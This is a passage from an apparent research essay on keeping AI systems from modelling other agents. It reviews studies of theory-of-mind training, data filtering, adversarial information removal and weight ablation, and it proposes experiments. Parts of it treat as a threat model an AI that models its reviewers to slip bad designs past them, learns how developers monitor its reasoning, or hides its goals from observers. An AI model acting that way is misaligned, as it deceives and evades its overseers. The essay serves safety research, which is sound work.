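None of these learners was rewarded directly for understanding other agents. Two studies from 2025 did reward language models for correct answers about what characters in stories believe. If this produced a general theory of mind, even a few such tasks in a training set would seriously undermine efforts to prevent agent modelling.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on every combination of three collections of theory-of-mind questions, producing seven models. The model wrote out its reasoning and received 1 point for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for using the right format. One collection consists of conversations that people join and leave, so they miss some of what the others say. Accuracy on its questions rose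 from 27% to 91.5% after training on them.

The improvement didn't carry over to other tests. On OpenToM, which was kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2%. The improvement didn't even carry over to a new form of question about the same kind of conversation. The model that had reached 91.5% when judging beliefs one at a time scored 40.9% when it had to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, compared with 43% for the untrained model.

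The clearest sign of a shortcut came from questions about nested beliefs. A first-order question asks where Anne thinks the marble is, and a fourth-order question asks what one character thinks about another's belief about a third's belief about a fourth's. Before training, the model answered 65.8% of first-order questions correctly and 34.2% of fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it answered 73.3% of first-order questions correctly and 94.2% of fourth-order ones, which it had never seen. Someone who had learned to reason about beliefs would find the fourth-order questions harder. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had probably found patterns in the templates that generated the stories, and that these are more useful at higher orders.

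Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models from the same family with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their results look more favourable. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version that can read very long texts rose from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, a collection of questions it was not trained on. It also wrote useful reasoning. When Lu and colleagues removed the conclusions from its reasoning on fourth-order questions and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3%.

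The smaller models improved almost as much without reasoning in this way. The model with 1.5 billion parameters raised its score on one benchmark from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its responses became 88.4% shorter. Lu and colleagues also trained models to reproduce the correct answers, with no reward for reasoning, and these often did as well or better. They infer that the benchmarks may not require simulating a character's mind step by step. However, this claim concerns only what the models write. A network can track a belief in its activations without putting it into words, as the probes on Mistral-7B showed, and neither study checked the activations for this.

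The disagreement over transfer probably reflects how different the new tests were from the training material. Scripts generate the ToMi stories, in which characters enter rooms and move objects between containers, and most of Lu and colleagues' training stories have the same form. A language model wrote the OpenToM stories, which come with other kinds of questions, such as whether a character thinks a container has become fuller. A shortcut that depends on the form of the stories would therefore still work on ToMi but fail on OpenToM.

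De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several large models that had received much more training in reasoning, including GPT-5 and Claude. The models answered nearly all of the classic false-belief tests correctly. The researchers also wrote new stories with small changes that make the standard answer wrong. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. Across all the altered stories, Claude scored 10 out of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without.

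De Haan and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model find the right answer more reliably but probably doesn't add new ways of thinking about minds. The sample is small, and Claude was the only model they could test both with and without reasoning. But if they are right, most of the ability to think about minds came from the earlier training on human writing. That would also explain why the model in Sarangi and Salam's study answered 59.2% of the OpenToM questions correctly beforehand, about as many as it did after any of the extra training.

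These findings are of limited help to a developer who wants to prevent agent modelling. They suggest that a few thousand questions about beliefs teach a small model very little about minds in general. But every model in these studies had already been trained on text about people, so the findings can't show what the same questions would do to a model that hadn't.

### A learner that meets other agents late

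None of these experiments covers the case the proposals depend on, in which a learner trains alone and meets another agent afterwards. The hide-and-seek transfer tests took agents from a world with opponents to tasks without them. Leela always had an opponent, and the language models had all learned from records of human activity. A direct test would train matched learners with and without other agents, then measure how much of a new agent's behaviour each must observe before it can predict that behaviour to a fixed accuracy.

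The hide-and-seek arena would be a reasonable place to run this experiment. In one group, each learner would search the arena alone for food, using boxes and ramps to reach it. In the other, each learner would do the same among simulated agents with various goals. Some of these agents would compete for the food, while others would help or ignore the learner. Both groups would have the same kind of network and the same reward.

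The empty arena would need moving objects too, or the second group might do better just because it had seen more movement. These could be drifting balls and doors with erratic motors, but not recordings of agents, because a learner could pick up the regularities of goal-directed movement from them. The hide-and-seek networks process information about other players with a separate set of weights, which would still be random in a learner that had trained alone. That learner might fail to predict the first agent it met only because those weights were untrained. Agents and moving objects should therefore reach the network through the same channel.

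The two groups are hard to match. If they train for equally long, one may end up better at everything, and its advantage on tasks with agents would be weak evidence about agent modelling. If each group instead trains until it reaches the same score on tasks without agents, such as counting hidden boxes, one may need far more training. It would be worth running both comparisons, because the first shows what a developer gets for a given amount of computing power and the second isolates the effect of having met other agents.

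An agent of a type that neither group had met would then enter the arena. At every step, a small predictor trained on the learner's activations would give a probability for each of the agent's possible moves. The experiment would measure $N$, the number of steps the learner has to observe before the predictor is right 80% of the time in situations it hasn't seen. These situations should differ in form from the earlier ones, since Sarangi and Salam found that success on one form of question can mean very little. For example, an agent that used to walk around a pit to reach its food might now face a wall with a gap in it. A harder version would move the food while the agent is away, so that the learner has to predict that the agent will search in the wrong place.

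The learner that trained alone might be slow with anything new, whether or not it is an agent. Researchers could check this by repeating the measurement with an unfamiliar object, such as a ball that bounces according to a strange rule. The delay that is specific to agents is then

$$A=\frac{N^{\text{agent}}_{\text{alone}}\,/\,N^{\text{agent}}_{\text{social}}}{N^{\text{object}}_{\text{alone}}\,/\,N^{\text{object}}_{\text{social}}}.$$

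Suppose the learner from the empty arena needs 8,000 steps to predict the agent and 2,000 to predict the ball, while the other learner needs 1,000 for each. The first learner takes eight times as long with the agent and twice as long with the ball, so $A$ is 8/2 = 4. A network with random weights should go through the same test, because Karvonen's comparison shows how much a probe can sometimes recover from an untrained network.

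The learner could learn about the new agent in two ways, which the experiment should test separately. With its weights frozen, it can use only its memory of what the agent has done so far. If training continues, its weights can also change. A developer can stop training before deploying a system, but a system without memory would be of little use for long tasks. Learners trained among many kinds of agents would have practised working out an agent's type from its recent behaviour. A learner from the empty arena might have practised something similar on doors, by working out from a few attempts whether a motor was faulty. If Richens and colleagues are right that single-agent tasks can give rise to abilities like social cognition, this practice with doors should carry over to agents fairly well.

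The experiment bears on more capable systems only if researchers repeat it at several network sizes. If $A$ fell towards 1 as the networks grew, training without agents would give little protection in the systems where it matters most. But even a constant or rising $A$ would not be enough to reassure a developer. Suppose that a much larger network from the empty arena needed 80 steps where one trained with other agents needed 10, with no difference between them on the ball. $A$ would then be 8, twice the earlier figure, but the system could still catch up within minutes of meeting someone. A developer would have to compare the number of steps with how much the system would see of people once deployed.

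The smaller versions would need modest compute. The standard hide-and-seek network had only 1.6 million parameters and reached the ramp-locking stage after 34 hours of training. Baker and colleagues found that learners given too little data per update never reached that stage, so if a learner in a small run fails to model other agents, the cause could be inadequate training.

Any result would apply first to simulated agents whose goals a program had assigned. A learner could need far longer to predict people than to predict an agent looking for food, because people act on customs, promises and things they have read. It could also need much less time if it had access to text, because it could learn about people without watching them.

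## Experiments: filtering what a language model reads

No one appears to have published an attempt to filter people out of the text that a language model learns from. But researchers have removed text about medicine and parts of biology from training sets, and one company has tried to remove text about hacking. These cases show how completely filtering can prevent a model from learning a subject, and what else the model loses.

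### Medicine, page by page and word by word

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep language models from learning medicine, which they called the forget domain. Everything else was the retain domain. Within it, they watched biology most closely, because it is close enough to medicine to show whether a filter removes too much. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared three kinds of filtering with no filtering.

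Document filtering drops a whole page if a classifier labels it medical. The other two methods act on individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. With token masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal does the same but also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the original.

One page in the data describes an indoor vegetable farm and mentions that its sterile conditions keep out salmonella. A document filter must keep or drop the whole page, while a token filter can blank out only the remark about salmonella. Such remarks are common, and only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens. The document classifier labelled 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so dropping the pages also discarded the other half.

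Rathi and Radford found the medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. They picked out about 600 features of an existing language model that respond to medical text, and used them to label a sample. They then trained a small classifier on this sample, because running the larger model over the whole training set would have taken too much compute. The method depends on a model that already represents the forget domain well and has features specific to that domain.

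The experiments used models of 521 million parameters and filters of varying strictness, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering did equal harm to a model's ability to predict medical text, token filtering consistently did less harm to its ability to predict biology text.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The main measure in the study compares a filtered model with the unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. If the filtered model took an amount of computing $C_f$ to train, and the matching unfiltered one would take $C_b$, the slowdown is

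$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, $S$ was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

These figures are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so the computing grew with the square of the number of parameters, and dividing it by 7,000 divides the size by about 84. On medical text, the model with token removal therefore did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would have done. Document filtering was like a cut to about 330 million. (None of the models in the comparison was as small as 22 million, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending a fitted line beyond the data.)

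The slowdown also grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a restriction to hold as systems improve. But it is a relative measure. Suppose that the loss on medical text is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and $bC^{-\alpha'}$ for filtered ones, where $C$ is the computing used. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$S = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_f^{\,1-\alpha'/\alpha}.$$

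Rathi and Radford found that $\alpha'$ was smaller than $\alpha$, which means that $S$ rises with compute. The filtered model's own loss still falls as long as $\alpha'$ is above zero, so the model gets better at medicine even as it falls further behind unfiltered models. For example, if $\alpha$ were 0.10 and $\alpha'$ were 0.05, a hundred times as much compute would make the slowdown ten times larger and lower the filtered model's medical loss by about a fifth.

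Which measure matters depends on the danger. The gap between the restricted and unrestricted models matters to a developer who wants to release a model that is useless to someone who could get a better one elsewhere. But if a developer fears that a system will get bad transit designs past its reviewers, the developer needs to know how well that system models reviewers, even if an unrestricted system would do it better.

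### How the filtered models performed

Loss on medical text is a slightly unfair test, because the filters prevent training on those tokens. So Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. All the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, but the filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered model on other sciences and on non-scientific subjects.

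The near-chance scores are weaker evidence than they look. Rathi and Radford had found that their smaller models were too weak for these exams even without a filter. At this scale, a model that is only moderately worse at medicine can drop to chance, which would explain why document filtering was enough even though it caused only a 30-fold slowdown. A much larger filtered model could be thousands of times less efficient than an unfiltered one and still pass the exams.

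The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and another language model graded the answers. Token filtering made correct answers far less common, by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text and up to 20 according to a caption. Performance on general instructions fell only very slightly.

Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with token masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine excluded psychology and mental illness, so the training data still included plenty of text about how people affect one another, and the model drew on it in place of the medical knowledge it lacked. A filter against agent modelling would have to remove the text about people that this filter kept.

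Rathi and Radford then tested whether a model can learn to decline questions about a subject it doesn't know. They trained each model to refuse health questions and answer others. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

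They suggest that the model with token removal has an easy task because it only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Consistent with this, small filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as unfiltered ones, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A system without human models could perhaps learn in the same way to decline work that involves people. But this would succeed only if the requests used unfamiliar words, and a request to shorten a bus route, for example, can affect thousands of people without mentioning them.

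### Errors in the labels

Even the best classifier in the study disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random and trained new models on the results. The first few extra errors weakened the filter most, and further errors had less and less effect.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to remove anything even slightly suspicious. This deletes nearly all of the forget domain and much of everything else, but a large enough model can still learn the other material from what remains. However, stricter filters made models worse in all areas. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or pages was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, which are much harder to produce.

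Timing mattered more. The filter was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford switched it on 40% of the way through training than when they used it from the start. This counts against Ngo's idea of starting with competing agents and removing them later, at least if game worlds resemble text in this respect.

### Biology, and training the subject back in

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and a cruder filter. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

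Their filter has up to two stages. The first searches each document for about 6,000 technical terms and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of documents. In the second, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. For most of the training text, the team skipped the second stage and deleted everything the first had flagged, preferring to remove too much rather than too little.

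The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to produce answers on the removed subject, and their general performance hardly changed. EleutherAI's summary, *Deep Ignorance*, mentions slight losses on a broad exam under the strictest filter. EleutherAI was surprised that deleting almost a tenth of the documents did so little harm, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That conclusion may hold only for subjects like this one, where most of what the filter deletes by mistake can be replaced.

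O'Brien and colleagues then trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens about the removed subject. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's throughout. Further training on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge. Methods that suppress knowledge after ordinary training did much worse, and training on unrelated text was enough to reverse their effect. Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". This overstates the results, since the models did acquire some of the knowledge.

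Three hundred million tokens is not much for a system that keeps training during deployment. If 1,000 people each wrote it 1,000 tokens a day, it would receive that many in 300 days, all from the people it worked with. The test stopped at 300 million tokens with the filtered models still behind, so it does not show when they would have caught up.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The most important limit in *Deep Ignorance* is that filtered models can use the removed information without further training if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of research papers on the removed subject. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guess. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. The filter had removed facts, but the models could still read a scientific paragraph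 and draw a conclusion from it.

The same applies to facts about particular people. Suppose a transit-planning system has never read anything about the planners who will review its work, but its instructions mention that the planners rejected three earlier designs for having too many transfers. The system now has that fact, however thorough the filter was. Any system that receives instructions from people will receive many facts like it.

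It is less clear what would happen if a filter removed the general ability to reason about what people want. A model can't use the information that somebody rejected a design unless it understands what rejecting a design means. Without that understanding, a sentence in the prompt might have little effect, and the filter would be much more robust than in biology. The model would also be very bad at following instructions. No experiment seems to have tested this, because no filter has removed that ability.

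Kyle O'Brien has become more pessimistic since the study. In an autumn 2026 post, he worried that his paper had made filtering look too good, and wrote that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve" (O'Brien, 2026). When the study first came out, a commenter had objected that a capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics, and that a developer could prevent this only by weakening the model's general knowledge or reasoning. Rathi and Radford also suggest that filtering could become less effective again in very large models, which may learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses or from examples in the prompt.

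The only evidence from a very large model comes from its developer. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and said it had removed material about hacking while keeping general coding. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

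So the model's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still did better than its predecessor because progress between the models outweighed the filter's effect. Hacking is also much harder to separate from coding than medicine is from the rest of an encyclopedia. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that hacking material was in the reinforcement learning tasks as well as the text. The overlap with coding, the model's size or gaps in the filter might explain the weaker result, but two scores can't show which. Agent modelling overlaps with other skills at least as much as hacking does, so Moonshot's result is probably a better guide to preventing it than the medical exam scores are.

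### Leaks through text

A filter can fail if small amounts of the forget domain survive it. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English pages, a few of which contained a phrase or a joke in French. Users could still get basic French out of it. They cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens, since a filter that judges whole pages keeps such scraps.

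Facts can be harder to filter out than French words, because a set of passages can imply a fact even when none of them is about it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on data that implied a piece of information without stating it, in five kinds of task. The models could then state the information and use it on new problems without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the training examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, which suggests that stronger models are better at inferring unstated information, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

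Suppose a developer deletes every sentence saying that reviewers prefer short reports, but leaves in thousands of project records. In most of these records, reviewers passed a short report and returned a long one for changes. No record is about anyone's preferences, so a classifier that checked each one separately would have no reason to remove any. A model trained on all of them could still learn that reviewers prefer short reports.

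Later work gives an example closer to agent modelling. In its review of earlier findings, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models that learn more from sources that other training data support than from sources that other training data contradict. The paper explains this as an inference about which sources are reliable. If that is right, the models formed a crude judgement of whoever supplied the information, even though the training data need not have labelled any source as reliable.

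Traits can also leak through text that another model has written. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed through harmless-looking data in the same way. The researchers found the effect only when teacher and student had started from the same base model. A peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to a summary from Nature Asia, the mechanism was still unclear and the traits were simple.

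Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile in the open models they tested. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, a student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training. Without the standing instructions that had opened every training example, the figure was 12.9%. The researchers couldn't examine the cause in OpenAI's models, where the effect is reliable, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning.

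Subliminal learning is therefore a minor concern for a developer who trains a new network from scratch. That network shares no base model with whatever wrote its training text, and training changes all of its weights. The student also acquires a preference of its own, which is different from an ability to predict the teacher. Ordinary leakage through machine-written text, as in Cannell's text game, is a bigger problem. Even a language model's physics lessons will reflect predictions about what human beginners find confusing.

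### A subject and a pervasive skill

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, because a model can be rude without precise knowledge. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

Some agent modelling relies on precise knowledge that appears in few documents, such as the names of a company's safety reviewers or the methods a laboratory uses to test its models. Rathi and Radford think their results probably extend to text about AI alignment and evaluation, including text about how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Removing such text from the training data might keep a system from starting work with a detailed picture of its overseers. That would help prevent deception and hidden activity,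 two of the dangers Kumar and Garrabrant describe, as long as nobody puts the information in a prompt.

The general ability to work out what somebody wants or believes doesn't come from a small share of documents. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* reports the claim that theory of mind arose spontaneously in language models, and leaves open how general this ability is. But if ordinary text is enough to produce even a limited version, there is no special set of documents to remove.

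The story of Noor and the oat milk shows that a token filter could do little about this. The filter can easily blank out "thinks" and "believes", but the story can be told without either word. Even if it reports only what anyone in the café could have seen or heard, ending with Noor telling the customer that the milk is oat, a model still learns about false belief from the order of events. The filter would have to remove the whole story to prevent that.

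Rathi and Radford describe the same gap in their method. Their classifier marks tokens that are about medicine, but a developer wants to remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine, and some of these may not look medical. The two sets may hardly overlap in agent modelling, although Rathi and Radford's results suggest that they mostly coincide in medicine.

Token masking would be particularly weak because a model still reads the masked tokens and can use them to predict the others. If a filter masked the sentence about the swap but kept what Noor tells the customer, training would still reward the model for tracking what she had seen. Token removal avoids this, but the blanks would show where the text had described people's thoughts.

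There is no published estimate, as far as can be found, of how much text a thorough filter would leave. A rough calculation shows how quickly whole documents disappear. Suppose that a share $p$ of sentences reveals what somebody wants or believes, and that these sentences fall at random. A page of 40 sentences then contains none of them with probability

$$(1-p)^{40}.$$

If $p$ is 5%, about 13% of pages survive. If $p$ is 30%, fewer than one in a million do. In real text, sentences of this kind cluster together, so more pages would survive than the formula implies. The surviving pages would mostly be proofs, tables, computer code and technical descriptions. Even these contain traces of their authors, as the bare lists of moves did in Karvonen's chess experiment.

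Removing so much text would limit the size of the model. Rathi and Radford's training recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter. If a developer began with 10 trillion tokens and 1% remained after filtering, those 100 billion tokens would be enough for a model with 5 billion parameters, smaller than the models in *Deep Ignorance* and hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developer could use programs to generate more material, such as algebra exercises or simulated physics, and could train on the remaining text more than once. The resulting model would be close to Hubinger's STEM AI and would have to compete with models trained on unfiltered text.

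A small experiment could replace some of this guesswork. Rathi and Radford trained all but their two largest models on two graphics processors, and someone could use the same method with people's aims and beliefs as the forget domain. One set of models would train on the filtered text, another on text with the same number of tokens removed at random, and a third on everything. Exam-style questions would be too hard for models this small, so the comparison should use the loss on the last word of short stories. That word would depend on a character's false belief in half of the stories and on what an out-of-date photograph shows in the other half, which takes similar reasoning but involves no mind. If the slowdown were large for beliefs and small for photographs, the filter would have removed something specific to agents. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt would then test whether the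 models lacked the skill or only needed prompting to use it.

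## Experiments: removing information about agents from inside a network

A developer who can't filter people out of the training text can still try to train the network not to carry information about people, or try to find and delete the parts of the network that carry it. Researchers have tried both methods, though mostly on information other than agent models.

### An adversary that found nothing

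In an early test of adversarial removal, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks to guess whether a tweet had contained a happy or an unhappy emoji, or whether it had mentioned another user. Each network turned the tweet into a list of numbers and based its guess on those. They then trained a separate classifier to guess the writer's race, gender or age group from the same numbers. They had balanced the data so that these traits didn't help with the original task and a blind guess would be right half the time. The classifier was right 59% to 72% of the time, so the numbers contained information about the writers that the original task didn't require.

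Next they added an adversary, using the gradient reversal layer that Ganin and colleagues had popularised. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, as it would if the information had been removed. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets.

| Task | Author's trait | Classifier, no adversarial training | Adversary during training | Fresh classifier afterwards |
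|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | about 50% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | about 50% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | about 50% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | about 50% | 57.3% |

For gender, the adversary did no better than chance, but the training had removed only about a sixth of the classifier's advantage over chance. A developer who looked only at the adversary's performance would have thought the removal was complete.

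The two scores probably differ because the network kept changing its representation while the adversary was learning to decode it. Training only required the network to hide the traits from that particular adversary. The fresh classifier was trained on a representation that no longer changed. Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the network had learned to hide the traits only for the tweets it trained on, but fresh classifiers recovered the traits from those tweets too. They found some evidence that rare words were partly responsible, since training has few chances to erase what a rare word reveals about the author.

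Stronger adversaries helped only a little, and no setting removed all of the information. Five adversaries at once reduced the leak about race in the emoji task from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten, the network couldn't learn the task. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlated, as traits and outcomes often are in real data, larger adversaries increased the leak.

An accuracy of 56% may sound harmless, but it applies to a single tweet. Suppose that a system sees 101 tweets by one person, makes a guess from each and goes with the majority. If the errors were independent, it would be right with probability

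$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.56^{k}\,0.44^{101-k}\approx 0.89.$$

Errors about the same person would not be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower. A system with memory could still combine weak traces here, as it could with successive images of the door.

Later erasure methods, such as the linear eraser by Belrose and colleagues, calculate what to remove instead of training networks against each other, which was unstable. This is an improvement, but the linear eraser might not have stopped Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifier from recovering the information, because that classifier had a hidden layer and so wasn't linear.

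### Penalising what actions reveal

A developer can also apply an information penalty to behaviour. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained a learner called Alice on a grid of 25 squares. The reward was in the top left or the top right corner, and Alice knew which. She trained alone to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta\, I(A;G\mid S),$$

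where $r$ is her reward and the second term measures how much her action $A$ reveals about the goal $G$ to somebody who can see her position $S$. A positive $\beta$ rewards her for revealing the goal, and a negative one penalises her for it. If she steps left only when the reward is on the left, that step gives the goal away. If she steps up in both cases, it reveals nothing.

With a negative $\beta$, Alice went up as far as she could before turning towards the reward, whereas with a positive $\beta$ her first step usually revealed the goal. Strouse and colleagues then trained a second learner, Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer when she hid the goal than when she shared it. In another game, Alice could take a detour to a master key that opened both doors, which left Bob uncertain of her goal for longer. When $\beta$ was negative, she learned to do this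 in about half of the training runs, even though the detour reduced her reward.

The penalty controls what Alice discloses, not what she knows about Bob. She learned to hide her goal before she had met Bob and without any model of him. The researchers had already accounted for a possible observer when they chose the penalty. A learner with no model of other agents can therefore still hide information from an observer if its training rewards doing so. To limit what Alice knows about Bob, a developer would have to penalise the information about him in her memory, and would need an adversary or something similar to measure it.

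### Looking for the user inside a chatbot

Researchers have to find an agent model inside a language model before they can delete it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a search for a chatbot's representations of its user. The researchers generated thousands of conversations with users of different ages, genders, levels of education and social classes, and trained linear probes to predict these traits from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, which seemed to show that the chatbot builds a model of its user.

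*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on this by running the same test without a language model. A simple classifier that received only counts of short strings of words and letters in the conversation scored 98% for age and 92% for gender, compared with 98% and 94% for the probes. The users in these conversations were role-played, and their wording revealed their age and gender. A probe would score well on any network that represents the words, so high accuracy can't show whether the chatbot has a user model. A better test would use conversations in which the user's wording doesn't reveal the trait.

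The same objection could apply to the probes that Zhu and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B to detect characters' beliefs. But these probes have better support, because pushing the model's activations along the probes' directions changed its answers about what characters believed.

The comparison also shows why a user model would be hard to delete. If a developer erases the direction for age from one layer, the conversation still contains the phrases from which a word counter can guess the user's age, and later layers can still use the representations of those phrases. The developer would have to erase the trait at every layer and every word, as Belrose and colleagues proposed, and even then a nonlinear trace might remain.

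### The weights that false-belief answers depend on

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched the weights of language models instead of their activations. They estimated how much a small change to each weight would harm a model's answers to questions about characters' beliefs. They then replaced the sensitive weights with an average value, except for those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. This changed at most one weight in 20,000.

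The effect was large for such a small change. Across eight kinds of story, the average score of Llama3-8B fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 66.9% to 43.4%. Random changes had no such effect. (These are the worst results from a range of settings, because Wu and colleagues reported whichever one did the most damage.)

Changing these weights impaired other abilities as well as theory of mind, so deleting them would not remove theory of mind alone. The altered models were worse at repeating a passage accurately, especially a long one, and most of them scored lower on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the mechanism these models use to track each word's position in a text. Jamba, a model that doesn't use this mechanism, scored slightly higher after the same treatment.

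The results for separate kinds of story also suggest a broader fault. A model that had lost only the idea of false belief should fail when a label misleads a character and succeed when the character knows the truth. The chat version of Llama3-8B instead improved from 87.5% to 96% on misleading labels and fell from 89.5% to 66.5% on stories in which the character knows the truth. It seems to have become worse at using the detail that the character had learned the truth. In the version without chat training, the score fell most on misleading labels, so the pattern varies between models.

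A model can follow the story of Noor and the oat milk only if it knows that she looked away before the swap. Order matters just as much in a recipe or a proof, so a developer who deleted the weights that track it would also make the model worse at reading those texts. A model that could still read them well would probably still have much of what it needs to track beliefs.

### Denying minds and understanding them

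Developers already train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. If this training also weakened theory of mind, it might be an easy way to suppress agent modelling. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested for this effect in three small chat models from Meta and Google. They compared each model with a version in which they had cancelled an activation direction associated with refusing unsafe requests, to approximate the model without its safety training.

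The altered models attributed minds much more readily. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings of how far chatbots have minds rose by 2.3 points, and their ratings for animals rose by 1.6. They also attributed more consciousness to themselves and were much more likely to express belief in God. Their accuracy on three sets of theory-of-mind questions changed by 2.4, 0.8 and −4.2 percentage points, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The 4.2-point fall came close to significance, but it means the models did slightly worse without the safety direction, so there is no sign that safety training had been suppressing this skill.

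Kim and colleagues also compared directions inside Llama-3-8B before and after its chat training. Unrelated directions are at right angles, and the angle widens as they become opposed. In one layer, the angle between safety and attributing minds grew from 97° to 122°, so after training the model represented talk of non-human minds as something like unsafe behaviour. The angle between safety and theory of mind went from 85° to 77°, but it hardly changed when averaged over all the layers.

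One of these abilities can change without the other because they involve different tasks. Deciding whether a chatbot has feelings means judging which things have minds. To predict what Noor will tell her customer, a model only has to track what she saw, and it can do this while denying that it has a mind. Training that discourages a model from talking about minds changes its answers, but doesn't discourage it from using information that helps with other tasks.

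The evidence is limited to three models with at most 9 billion parameters, and a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be real. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this evidence. In several open models, training after pretraining improved general language understanding but tended to lower accuracy on the harder theory-of-mind tasks. That training changes far more than refusals, however, so the two findings could both be right. A lower score may also mean that a model uses the skill less reliably, as the Mistral model did, and a developer couldn't treat that as removal of the skill.

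### Confining a skill to parts that can be deleted

Capabilities that developers remove after training have often proved recoverable, so researchers have intervened during training, while the places where the network stores what it learns can still change.

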